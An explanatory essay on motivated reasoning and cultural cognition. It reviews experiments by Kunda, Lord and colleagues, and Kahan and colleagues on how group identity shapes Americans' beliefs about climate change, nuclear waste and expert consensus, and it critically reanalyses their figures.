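# Motivated reasoning and group identity in disputes over climate policy and nuclear energy

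## Motivated reasoning, group identity and the two disputes

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Psychologists and political scientists use the idea to explain why people who disagree about a policy so often disagree about the facts as well. Climate change and nuclear power are useful to study together because, in the United States, the political left and right each tend to disagree with experts about one of them. People on the right are more likely than people on the left to doubt that human activity is warming the planet, while people on the left are more likely to think nuclear power is dangerous. The leading explanation is that people weigh evidence so as to protect their standing in a group they belong to, though some researchers doubt that the experiments show this.

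Suppose a weather agency announces that last year was the hottest on record. One reader takes this as further evidence that the planet is warming. Another notes that it was an El Niño year, when a periodic warming of the Pacific raises temperatures around the world, and that cities have grown up around many of the thermometers. Both rely on facts. Now suppose the following year is slightly cooler. The first reader points out that El Niño has faded, while the second accepts the new figure without questioning the thermometers. Each reading is defensible on its own, but the change of standard between the two years looks suspicious.

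### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between an accuracy goal, which is the wish to reach the true answer to a question, whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is the wish to reach a particular answer.

Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by warning people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People who get the warning rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The warning helps only if it comes before the evidence, which suggests that the goal changes how people take in information. However, in one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify themselves thought harder but did worse, because they gave weight to irrelevant details.

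Directional goals shape what people remember and the arguments they build. A student who wants to believe in a bright academic future recalls past successes more readily than failures, and may form a theory about why their personality suits university. The student does not notice that the search was selective, or that a different wish would have brought back different memories. But Kunda's account places a central limit on this process. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot find enough to support it. Directional goals therefore have the most room where evidence is plentiful and mixed, and a motivated reader has a great deal to choose from in both climate science and reactor safety.

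Kunda also described the standing objection to motivated reasoning. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that they could explain every supposed case without a motive. Perhaps people reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions look more plausible.

### Biased assimilation

Most later work builds on an experiment about the death penalty. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) proposed that people with strong opinions accept findings that support their views at face value and look for faults in findings that contradict them, a tendency called biased assimilation. The researchers studied 48 Stanford undergraduates, picked from a group of 151 for their firm and consistent views on capital punishment. Half supported it and half opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter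 murder and the other that they do not, along with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms. The students then rated the studies on a scale from −8 to 8.

Supporters of the death penalty rated how well the researchers had done each study, giving the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The mixed evidence seemed to have moved the two groups further apart, as supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more in favour and opponents 1.7 points more against.

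The first half of that result has held up well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found almost the same ratings. The finding that the two camps moved apart has not held up well. Lord and his colleagues had no control group, and they asked students to report how their opinions had changed instead of comparing answers before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that made the direct comparison has found the camps moving apart. In their own larger experiment, which randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence, both sides moved in the direction of whatever evidence they got. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

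A person can call a study shoddy and still give it some credence. Ratings of evidence and changes of belief are different measurements, and many arguments about motivated reasoning come from treating them as the same.

### Bayes' rule

To say that someone has weighed evidence badly, one needs an idea of weighing it well. Bayes' rule supplies the usual standard. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, asked whether people update their beliefs by this rule or screen out what they dislike, and built a formal model that covers both possibilities. In its simplest form the rule reads:

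**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds a person assigns before seeing the evidence express their prior belief. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no reason to change the odds, since it is equally likely either way.

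Two hypothetical people, Ann and Ben, disagree about whether a planned nuclear waste store will leak within a century. Ann thinks the probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Ben thinks it is 80%, or 4 to 1. A survey team then reports a fault in the rock. Such a report has an 80% chance of appearing if the store is going to leak and a 20% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 4, and each person's odds are multiplied by 4. Ann's odds become 1 to 1, or 50%, and Ben's become 16 to 1, or about 94%. They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction, and the gap has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 44.

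Now suppose Ann decides that the survey team is incompetent and sets the ratio at 1. She stays at 20% while Ben goes to 94%, so the gap grows to 74 points. Ann's choice is motivated reasoning if she discounted the team because she disliked its finding and would have trusted a clean report from the same people, but she has done nothing wrong if the team has a record of false alarms. An observer who sees only her final answer cannot tell which reason she had. This problem is the objection from the 1970s in numerical form, and it is hard to design an experiment that overcomes it.

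### Identity and cultural worldviews

This doesn't explain why a person would want one answer about sea levels or reactors over another. Few people have a personal reason to hope that carbon dioxide is harmless. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) suggested in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* that the motive is social. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group.

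White men in America worry less than women and minorities about many dangers, from pollution to handguns, and differences in education do not explain the gap. In a survey of 1,800 people, Kahan and his colleagues found that race and sex made a difference only in combination with certain values. The white men who worried less were those with a hierarchical and individualistic outlook. The researchers interpreted this lack of worry as a way of defending activities that gave such men their social standing, but they inferred that motive from correlations and did not observe it directly.

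An earlier version of the idea comes from anthropology. Douglas, a British anthropologist, and Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people with different ways of life single out different dangers, because calling a practice dangerous is a way to condemn the people who do it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that, for protest movements, this implies one can predict which cause a group will take up by asking what the group needs to stay together.

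They sorted ways of life on two dimensions. One runs from societies with fixed ranks to societies where anyone may fill any role. The other runs from societies where people fend for themselves to societies where they depend on one another. People who prize free enterprise should then be slow to believe in environmental dangers, because that belief can lead to regulation. People who respect rank should also be slow to believe, because such warnings amount to an accusation against those in charge. People who favour equality and solidarity already suspect industry of causing injustice, so they should find it easy to believe that it also poisons the air.

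Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, describes how researchers turned this scheme into a questionnaire. People mark how far they agree with each of a set of statements, on four or six levels. Thirteen of the statements place them between hierarchy and equality:

- "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."
- "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society."

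Seventeen more place them between individualism and community:

- "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."
- "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met."

The researchers reverse the scoring of the egalitarian and communitarian statements and combine each person's answers into one score per scale. The two scores together define the person's cultural worldview. Hierarchical individualists, who score high on both scales, tend to rate industrial and environmental risks as low, while egalitarian communitarians, who score low on both, tend to rate them as high. A shorter version uses six statements for each scale. Answers within each short scale are reasonably consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency that runs up to 1) of 0.76 for individualism and 0.84 for hierarchy.

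An earlier set of questions, by Wildavsky's student Karl Dake, had a separate scale for each worldview, so one person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Two continuous scales avoid this problem, but many of their statements are plain political opinions. Someone who agrees that free markets meet people's needs better than government programmes has already indicated a fair amount about their view of carbon taxes, so a correlation between that answer and doubts about climate change need not reflect any deep cultural allegiance. The scales are also American, which Mary Douglas herself complained about, and Kahan expected them to perform poorly in translation.

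Douglas and Wildavsky had argued that people hold certain beliefs about danger because those beliefs sustain their way of life, which leaves it unclear how a group's needs come to shape a member's beliefs. Kahan departed from them on this important point by looking for causes in the psychology and interests of individuals.

### What a person gains by conforming

According to the incentive argument, a sensible person might let a group settle a question of fact on an issue like climate change because being wrong has almost no consequences for that person, while voicing an opinion the group rejects might lose them a friend or a job. An average American accounts for about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, out of a world total of about 38 billion tonnes, or less than one part in two billion. One person's vote or purchase therefore changes the climate too little for anyone to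 detect.

A mistaken belief can benefit the person who holds it while harming society. Let *h* be the total harm that one person's mistaken belief does to society, shared equally among *N* people, and let *s* be what that person gains by agreeing with friends. The person bears only *h*/*N* of the harm, so conforming benefits them whenever *s* is larger than *h*/*N*, but society loses overall whenever *s* is smaller than *h*. With *N* in the hundreds of millions, nearly every realistic value of *s* falls between *h*/*N* and *h*. Everyone does what is individually sensible, and the public ends up unable to agree about a danger that threatens all of it. An early version of *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (2012), by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, called this the "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin by each adding one more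 cow.

The same reasoning applies to nuclear power, since no one citizen decides whether a country builds reactors. It should not hold where a belief has private consequences. Ebrahimi (2025), in *Climate Change Denial as Identity Defence*, asks why so many farmers who accept that droughts are getting worse remain sceptical of climate change. The incentive argument can explain this. A farmer who misjudges the rain loses the crop, but a farmer's view on the cause of the drought does not affect this year's harvest and may matter a good deal to the neighbours. However, the article is an opinion piece with no new data, and its examples illustrate the theory but do not test it.

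The argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that groups punish dissent, or at least that their members expect them to. The second is that this pressure affects beliefs even though people cannot simply decide what to believe, which Kunda's account of selective memory helps to explain. The third is that pretending is harder than believing. A person could accept the science in private and repeat the group's view in public, keeping both their friends and an accurate belief. Unless pretence is tiring or easy to detect, the argument predicts only that people will express the group's view, whether or not they believe it.

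There is now direct evidence on the first assumption. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) asked 500 American partisans about a party member who adopts the other party's view on abortion, immigration or guns. Half predicted how a fellow party member would treat them if they switched, and the other half said how they would treat a fellow party member who switched. On a 1-to-7 scale of rejection, the predictions averaged 3.95 and the reported reactions 2.59.

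People may describe themselves as more tolerant than they are, so a second study put money at stake. The researchers paired 278 people with a member of their own party for a five-minute chat, then told one of each pair that the other had softened slightly on a party issue. About 19% of the people who had supposedly softened predicted that their partner would ask to work with someone else, but only 8% of partners did.

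Dissent thus carries a smaller penalty than people fear, at least among strangers. Spelman and colleagues cite other research in which partisans do judge members of their own side more harshly for being receptive to opposing views, and relatives or workmates might well be harsher than a stranger in a chatroom. Neither of the two studies discussed here covered climate change or nuclear power. An exaggerated fear would support the incentive argument as well as a justified one, since people act on what they expect. But in a pilot survey of 131 partisans who had moved away from their party's view on an issue, those who expected harsher treatment were somewhat more likely to keep quiet about the change. Their beliefs had changed despite the expected penalty, and they then censored themselves. This fits the theory that group pressure affects what people say at least as well as the theory that it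 affects what they believe.

### What experts know, and where they disagree

Experts are more certain of some things than others, so judging whether either side departs from them requires knowing where they stand on each question. There is no serious scientific dispute about the cause of recent warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Scientists are less certain how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. The panel's likely range for a doubling of the concentration is 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius, and estimates of the economic damage vary far more widely.

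There is also firm evidence that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal or gas per unit of electricity. Our World in Data, a research group based at Oxford, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power, which is about the same as wind and solar. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Researchers disagree about how many cancers Chernobyl will eventually cause, but even with ten times as many deaths, nuclear power's death rate would be roughly one eightieth of coal's.

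Beyond that record, experts disagree, most sharply about cost. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost over 30 billion dollars against an early estimate of 14 billion, and came into service about seven years late. South Korea has built reactors for much less, and energy economists argue over which experience is the better guide. Finland has dug a deep repository for its waste, while the United States has failed for decades to agree on a site. Specialists also differ on how far to trust engineers' calculations of severe accidents. American regulators aim for no more than one damaged core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 4,000. Three of the five were at Fukushima and had a common cause, so someone predicting the number of accidents, rather than of damaged reactors, would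 count them as one, which brings the rate to about one in 7,000.

It is a factual error to say that nuclear power has killed more people per unit of electricity than coal, but someone who accepts the figures may still oppose reactors because of their values. They may mind a small chance of losing a whole district more than a steady toll of deaths from air pollution, or think it wrong to leave dangerous waste to people not yet born. Someone can likewise accept everything the climate panel has concluded and oppose a carbon tax because of who would pay it. Surveys often fail to separate factual beliefs from values. A question about how "serious" a risk is measures both, but the theory of identity-protective cognition is about the beliefs.

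### The partisan gap on climate

The best-known international comparison has this flaw, though the flaw can't easily explain the size of the American gap. When the Pew Research Center polled 19 countries in 2022, 85% of American liberals called climate change a major threat to their country, against 22% of American conservatives. This 63-point gap was the widest in the survey. Left and right also differed by more than ten points in Australia, Canada and Germany. Americans as a whole have since grown somewhat more worried. In March 2025, Gallup found that 48% expected global warming to pose a serious threat in their lifetime, the highest share it had recorded.

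Opinion on nuclear power splits in the opposite direction from opinion on climate policy, and less sharply. Support for nuclear power has been rising in both American parties. If identity alone drove people's views of risk, the hierarchical individualist who dismisses climate warnings and the egalitarian communitarian who fears reactors would be making the same kind of mistake, each favoring their own group's position.

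## Who counts as an expert: a 2009 experiment on climate, nuclear waste and guns

People who reject what most experts say about a danger may believe that most experts agree with them. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, investigated how such a belief could arise. In July 2009 they scored 1,500 American adults on the two worldview scales and asked them about climate change, burying nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns. They chose these subjects because the cultural groups disagree about the facts of each. The study included a survey of what people thought most scientists believe and an experiment on whom people are willing to call an expert.

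### What each group thought scientists believe

In the survey, participants read a factual claim and said whether most expert scientists agree with it, most disagree with it, or experts are divided. Among egalitarian communitarians, 68% thought most experts agree that human activity is causing global warming, compared with about 12% of hierarchical individualists. Of the hierarchical individualists, 55% thought experts were divided and 32% thought most experts disagree. Even on the simpler claim that temperatures are rising, 78% of egalitarian communitarians but only 19% of hierarchical individualists thought most experts agree.

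The pattern reversed for nuclear waste, but the gap was much smaller. Among hierarchical individualists, 37% thought most experts agree that deep underground storage is safe, compared with 20% of egalitarian communitarians. In each group, 45% thought experts were divided. That leaves about 18% of hierarchical individualists and 35% of egalitarian communitarians who thought most experts consider burial unsafe. On guns, 47% of hierarchical individualists thought experts agree that letting people carry concealed handguns reduces crime, while 47% of egalitarian communitarians thought experts reject that claim.

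To judge who was right, the researchers used reports from the National Academy of Sciences, which convenes committees of specialists to review evidence for the American government. The Academy's committees had accepted that human activity is warming the planet, so most hierarchical individualists were wrong about that. A 1990 committee had found a worldwide scientific consensus in favour of burying nuclear waste deep underground, so most egalitarian communitarians were wrong about that. On guns, a 2004 committee concluded that the evidence did not show whether laws allowing concealed handguns raise or lower crime. The 47% of each group who thought experts agreed with them were therefore claiming more than the committee had.

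In a later essay, *What is the "science of science communication"?*, Kahan (2015) described all the groups as equally likely to be right or wrong when measured against the Academy's reports. The results for climate and nuclear waste were not quite that even. Averaged across the questions on human-caused warming and nuclear waste, about 44% of egalitarian communitarians and 25% of hierarchical individualists gave the Academy's answer. Hierarchical individualists did better than egalitarian communitarians on waste, but 63% of them still missed the Academy's answer. Kahan also wrote that every group strongly believed the scientific consensus was on its side. That overstates the result for nuclear waste, where "divided" was the most common answer in both groups.

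The benchmark for expert opinion also matches the question less closely for nuclear waste than for climate. The 1990 committee compared ways of handling the waste and called deep burial the best available, but participants had to say whether experts think burial is safe. The committee also harshly criticised the American burial programme and thought it unlikely to succeed as the government was then running it. Someone who had read the whole report might reasonably have answered that experts were divided.

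### The same professor with two opinions

Survey answers like these have many possible causes. The two groups may, for example, read different newspapers and so hear from different scientists. Kahan and his colleagues therefore controlled what people heard. They asked participants to imagine a friend who was trying to make up their mind about an issue and planned to read a book on it. The friend first wanted to know whether the author seemed to be a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Participants saw the author's photograph, a short list of credentials and an excerpt from the book, then gave their opinion.

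The researchers invented the authors and gave them strong credentials. The climate scientist, Robert Linden, was a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate from Harvard. Oliver Roberts was a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley who had studied at Princeton, and the gun expert was a Stanford criminologist. All three were members of the National Academy of Sciences.

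Only the excerpt varied. A random half of the participants read a passage in which Linden called human-caused warming beyond reasonable scientific dispute and warned of floods and droughts. The other half read one in which Linden called it premature to blame carbon dioxide, arguing that temperatures had not risen since 1998 and that the forecasts relied on computer models. In one version of the Roberts excerpt, he warned that nobody can guarantee that the rock around a waste store will stay stable or that the containers will last. In the other, he argued that burial is safe, citing bedrock at Oklo in Gabon that has held the products of natural nuclear reactions for some two billion years.

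When Linden warned about the climate, 88% of egalitarian communitarians considered him an expert, against 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he expressed doubt, the figures were 47% and 86%. (These percentages come from the text of the paper. A chart in the preprint differs by a few points, but The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, a summary of the published version, repeats the 88% and 86%.) His credentials were the same in both cases, but the share who considered him an expert was 41 percentage points lower among egalitarian communitarians when he expressed doubt, and 63 points lower among hierarchical individualists when he warned. The results for the criminologist were similar. When he warned that concealed handguns were dangerous, 80% of egalitarian communitarians and 23% of hierarchical individualists called him an expert. Readers were also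 more likely to consider Roberts an expert when his position matched their worldview, but the effect was smaller.

Participants were randomly assigned an excerpt to read, so a general distrust of scientists cannot explain these results. Hierarchical individualists were willing to defer to a professor from a famous university as long as he doubted that carbon dioxide was causing global warming. Kahan compares the participants to students from rival colleges in a 1954 experiment, who watched the same film of a football game and disagreed about the fouls.

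The percentages exaggerate how divided the public is because they compare only two groups, at opposite corners of the worldview scales. They leave out people who combine respect for hierarchy with a strong sense of community, and people who combine support for equality with individualism.

### A biased count of experts

People may form their idea of scientific opinion by keeping a rough count of the experts they come across, which would explain the results of both the survey and the experiment. Few people have read an Academy report, but most have seen scientists on television or in the newspaper. If they dismiss scientists whose conclusions they dislike as not real experts, the count will favour their own side. Each group will then sincerely believe it is following the science. Simply telling people to trust scientists would not settle the dispute, because both sides think they already do.

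The experiment's figures give a rough idea of how far this process could go. Suppose people accept scientists as experts at the rate their group accepted Linden when he took the same position. If hierarchical individualists hear from 100 climate scientists, of whom 90 warn about warming and 10 express doubt, they will accept about 21 of the 90 (23%) and 9 of the 10 (86%). About 71% of the scientists they accept will be warning about warming. The table gives the same calculation for other mixtures.

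| Share of scientists heard who warn about warming | Share counted by egalitarian communitarians | Share counted by hierarchical individualists |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 71% |
| 75% | 85% | 45% |
| 50% | 65% | 21% |

This calculation is rough because each participant rated Linden only once. The 23% is the share of people who accepted one scientist, but the calculation treats it as the share of scientists one person would accept. Still, it suggests that biased counting is not enough by itself to make hierarchical individualists think experts are divided or mostly doubtful. If they heard from climate scientists in roughly their true proportions, they would dismiss most of them, but a clear majority of those they accepted would still think the planet is warming. They would reach a different conclusion only if doubters made up a much larger share of the scientists they heard from than of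 the profession.

News coverage can create that imbalance. Derek Koehler, a University of Waterloo psychologist interviewed in The Narwhal's *We're easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows*, became interested in the problem when he noticed the gap between public and expert opinion on climate change. He studied false balance, the habit of quoting one expert from each side however lopsided expert opinion is. His experiments used economic questions and film reviews, which avoided the political loyalties that come with climate. People who were shown how many experts took each side became worse at telling near-unanimity from real disagreement when they also read a comment from each side. Readers could therefore misjudge the consensus even with no group to defend, and group loyalty would further distort an already distorted sample. People also choose some of their news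 and most of their friends, so a group's members may rarely hear from the experts they would have rejected.

However, the researchers in the 2009 study observed only a single judgment of a single author and inferred what many such judgments would add up to. They did not follow participants over time to see whether rejecting one scientist changed their idea of what scientists in general believe.

### The weaker effect for nuclear waste

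Kahan and his colleagues could only guess why people were less partisan about Roberts. One possible reason is that the public dispute over nuclear power had become less intense. By 2009, the Three Mile Island accident was thirty years old, and a person's opinion on waste storage probably revealed less about their friends and politics than their opinion on climate change did. If so, people had less reason to reject Roberts for taking the side their group opposed.

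The survey results are consistent with this explanation, since the two groups were 56 points apart on whether experts agree about human-caused warming and only 17 points apart on nuclear waste. But the survey gap and the gap over Roberts may have the same cause, in which case neither explains the other. Nuclear waste was also still a political issue. In 2009 the Obama administration was abandoning the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which angered many Republicans. A proper test would ask people how strongly they associate each opinion with one side, then check whether their judgments of experts become more partisan as that association gets stronger.

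A less social explanation works about as well. Nearly half of each group already thought experts were divided about burying nuclear waste, and someone who thinks so should not be surprised to find a competent engineer on either side. It is also hard to write two equally persuasive excerpts, and the striking example of Oklo may have impressed some readers who were otherwise inclined to worry.

*We believe experts who confirm our beliefs* (2010), a news release from the Université de Montréal, describes how two of its political scientists, Éric Montpetit and Érick Lachapelle, adapted the experiment for 156 of their own undergraduates. Among students who were wary of nuclear waste, 85% found Roberts credible when he shared their concern. When he defended burial, the share fell 24 points to 61%, still a comfortable majority.

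Montpetit and Lachapelle also looked at language, and were surprised that supporters of Quebec's independence found an English-speaking expert more credible than a French-speaking one, by 89% to 74%. If people simply trusted members of their own group, the French-speaking expert should have scored higher. Montpetit suggested that separatists might feel some inferiority about their own community, but he came up with this explanation after seeing the result. The result might equally be chance, since the researchers considered the sample too small for firm conclusions. The students' reaction to Roberts does fit the American result, but the release groups them by their opinion of nuclear waste rather than by cultural worldview, which makes it hard to tell group loyalty from confidence in one's own opinion.

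### Prior beliefs and the trouble with one rating

The American experiment has the same difficulty. If a chemistry professor's book denied that water contains oxygen, a reader could reasonably conclude that the professor was unreliable, because a bizarre claim is evidence about the person who makes it. Someone already confident that human activity is warming the planet had a similar reason to doubt Linden when he denied that there was good evidence for it, and the reverse held for someone confident that it is not. Kahan and his colleagues did not measure participants' beliefs before they read the excerpt, so the ratings could reflect ordinary updating from different prior beliefs, with no wish to protect an identity.

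Some evidence suggests that such beliefs matter. In *The (im-)moral scientist?*, a small study from 2022, people who agreed more strongly that human carbon dioxide emissions change the climate also thought that more scientists agreed with them, and rated scientists as more competent. The correlation does not show whether thinking well of scientists leads people to accept human-caused warming or the other way around.

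Even if it is reasonable to trust a scientist less for making an implausible claim, biased counting involves a further mistake. Suppose a hierarchical individualist dismisses nine climate scientists because their conclusion seems wrong, and accepts a tenth who expresses doubt. The tenth scientist adds very little support for doubt, because the individualist used their own opinion to choose which experts to count. If they then cite the resulting consensus as a separate reason for that opinion, they count the opinion twice. This is a mistake on any account of good reasoning, whatever the motive for the dismissals, but the experiment did not test whether people make it.

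The rating is also ambiguous. "Trustworthy" and "knowledgeable" are different qualities, and a participant could have thought that Linden knew a great deal about meteorology but was misleading the public. Asked about advising a friend, a participant might have recommended against the book because it seemed wrong, without having any opinion of its author's training. The excerpts also contained arguments as well as conclusions. A reader who knew that 1998 was an exceptionally hot El Niño year would have recognised it as a poor starting point for measuring a trend, and could have rated Linden lower for that reason alone.

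A project at the University of California, Irvine comes closer to showing that people's view of the expertise itself is distorted. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, Güngör and colleagues found that people overrated the qualifications of experts they favoured, judging their academic background more relevant and their experience more extensive than the biographical facts warranted. Disagreeing with an expert's conclusion may be a reason to doubt their judgment, but it does not change where they studied or how long they have worked in the field. Güngör thinks people overrate these experts because they care about expertise and know what a good expert should look like.

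### Later studies of perceived expertise

In a later, much larger Quebec study, *Public Perceptions of Expert Credibility on Policy Issues*, Lachapelle, Montpetit and Gauvin (2014) surveyed 1,507 adults about experts on climate change, shale gas, mobile phones and wind farms. People found an expert more credible when the expert presented the issue in a way that suited their worldview, which supports the American result in a different country and on new subjects. The researchers also found limits to the effect, and they did not include nuclear power. No study has yet repeated the original climate and nuclear experiment on a large national sample while also recording participants' prior beliefs.

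Other researchers have asked what people infer about a scientist's politics. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues...*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 American adults a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Wilson warned of the dangers of climate change, marijuana, flu or severe weather, without recommending any policy. The researchers expected readers to think he was liberal if he wrote about climate and conservative if he wrote about marijuana, and to trust him more if he seemed to share their politics.

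This happened only some of the time. Liberals revised their idea of Wilson's politics most when he warned about marijuana, while the choice of subject made less difference to conservatives. The results are much less clear than those for Linden, perhaps because the designs differed. Wilson always warned of a danger and only the subject changed, whereas Linden took opposite sides of a single dispute. Readers can easily tell which side a scientist is on when he says that the evidence for human-caused warming is weak, but a warning about flu or even climate change leaves them less sure.

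Liberals generally trust scientists more than conservatives do, but *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, confirmed that the link between ideology and trust is stronger for some scientific occupations than for others. The 2009 experiment could not have detected such differences because it used one kind of expert for each topic and gave them all similarly distinguished careers.

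*Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo Reyes Cordova, a doctoral researcher at Sciences Po in Paris. Reyes Cordova asked 1,054 American adults to rate the accuracy of four claims, including that human activity is changing the climate. Some participants saw the claim with no source, and others saw it attributed to a scientist. Conservatives rated the climate claim as more accurate when it was attributed to an environmental or agricultural scientist than when it had no source. The attribution made no difference to liberals, who mostly accepted the claim anyway.

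The sample was not nationally representative, and the benefit of naming an expert was modest. But if conservatives gave no weight to experts who say that people are warming the planet, naming one should not have helped. Reyes Cordova measured belief in a claim, while Kahan and his colleagues measured opinions of the person making it. The two may not match, as happened with the Stanford students who found fault with studies of the death penalty.

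## Whether scientific skill widens the divide

A popular explanation for public doubt about climate change is poor understanding of science, rather than group loyalty. Climate science is difficult, most people have learned little of it, and people who struggle with evidence rely on gut feeling, which is a poor guide to slow and distant dangers. If this is right, people who understand science better should worry more about the climate, and cultural groups should disagree less as their members' understanding improves.

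Kahan and colleagues tested both predictions in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, using a January 2010 survey of 1,540 American adults, and neither held. People often cite the paper as proof that teaching science will not settle public disputes about risk, but its figures support that claim much better for climate change than for nuclear power.

### How the survey measured skill

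Participants rated how much risk climate change and nuclear power each pose to health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The averages were 5.7 for climate change and 6.1 for nuclear power. They also answered the short version of the worldview questionnaire and took two tests.

One test had eight questions on basic science, from a set that the National Science Foundation, an American funding agency, uses to track public knowledge. About 62% of participants knew that electrons are smaller than atoms, and 68% knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses. The other test had fourteen questions on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants had to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, which 12% of participants gave. The intuitive answer,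 10 cents, is wrong because the bat alone would then cost $1.10.

The hardest question was how likely a woman is to have a tumour after a positive mammogram. Out of 100 women, 10 have a tumour, and the scan correctly flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. So 9 of the 18 positive results are correct, and the answer is 50%. Participants were given all the numbers they needed to apply Bayes' rule, and 3% of them solved it.

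The researchers combined the two tests into a single score of scientific skill. Hierarchical individualists did slightly better than egalitarian communitarians, averaging 8.0 against 7.5 on numeracy and 6.3 against 6.0 on science. Their doubts about climate change therefore can't come from knowing less basic science than the other side. But none of the questions was about the climate, and the one closest to nuclear power was whether all radioactivity is man-made. The survey measured general ability and schooling, so it cannot show what happens when people learn how the greenhouse effect or a reactor works.

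### The gap at low and high skill

Across the whole sample, people with more skill worried very slightly less about climate change. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was −0.05 for the science test and −0.09 for numeracy. Correlations this small matter only because the theory that the public knows too little predicted positive ones. Worldview made a far bigger difference. Hierarchical individualists rated climate change 3.15 out of 10 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4. Skill alone accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's ratings, while skill and worldview together accounted for 30%.

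Greater skill was also associated with slightly more worry among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12).

The paper's supplement gives the formulas behind this result. Let *S* be a person's skill, *H* their score on the hierarchy scale and *I* their score on the individualism scale. Each counts standard deviations above or below the average, a standard deviation being a typical distance from the average. Predicted worry about climate change, in the same units, is:

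**worry = −0.04*S* − 0.46*H* − 0.30*I* − 0.05*HS* − 0.02*IS***

The last two terms, called interaction terms, allow the effect of skill to vary with worldview. A hierarchical individualist who is one standard deviation above average on all three measures has *S*, *H* and *I* equal to 1, so predicted worry is −0.87. An equally skilled egalitarian communitarian has *H* and *I* equal to −1, so predicted worry is 0.79. The gap between them is 1.66. If both people have low skill, with *S* equal to −1, the gap is 1.38. The formula for nuclear power has the same form, with coefficients of −0.28, −0.23, −0.11, −0.04 and −0.05.

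| Predicted worry, in standard deviations from the average | Low skill | High skill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: egalitarian communitarians | 0.73 | 0.79 | +0.06 |
| Climate: hierarchical individualists | −0.65 | −0.87 | −0.22 |
| **Climate: gap** | **1.38** | **1.66** | **+0.28** |
| Nuclear power: egalitarian communitarians | 0.53 | 0.15 | −0.38 |
| Nuclear power: hierarchical individualists | 0.03 | −0.71 | −0.74 |
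| **Nuclear power: gap** | **0.50** | **0.86** | **+0.36** |

On the original 0-to-10 scale, the climate gap grows from about 4.7 to 5.6 points, and the nuclear gap grows from 1.5 to 2.6.

On climate, the gap between less skilled members of the two groups is already five sixths as large as the gap between highly skilled members, so most of it does not depend on skill. The interaction terms, which produce all of the widening, raise the share of variation explained from 30% to 31% for climate and from 15% to 16% for nuclear power. Rounding exaggerates these increases, which are about 0.3 and 0.4 of a percentage point when calculated from the supplement's test statistics. The climate result only narrowly passes the usual test of statistical significance.

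Even a weak effect is a problem for the theory that ignorance causes the dispute, because that theory predicts that the gap shrinks as scientific skill rises. But it is much safer to conclude from these data that the gap did not shrink than that skill drives people apart.

### Growing apart while moving the same way

The gap between the groups widens with scientific skill on both subjects, but in different ways. On climate, it widens slightly, mainly because more skilled hierarchical individualists are less worried than less skilled ones. On nuclear power, more skilled people in both groups are less worried, but the difference is about twice as large among hierarchical individualists. A gap can widen even when skill improves judgment in both groups, so a wider gap alone doesn't show that skill fails to help.

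On both climate and nuclear power, the survey supports the claim that knowledge does not help, if helping means bringing the groups into agreement. If helping means bringing people closer to the evidence, the survey supports the claim only on climate. Because nuclear power has a low death rate, lower ratings of its danger are closer to the evidence, and skilled people of both outlooks give lower ratings than less skilled people who share their outlook. Among egalitarian communitarians, the highly skilled rate the danger at about 6.5 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for those with low skill.

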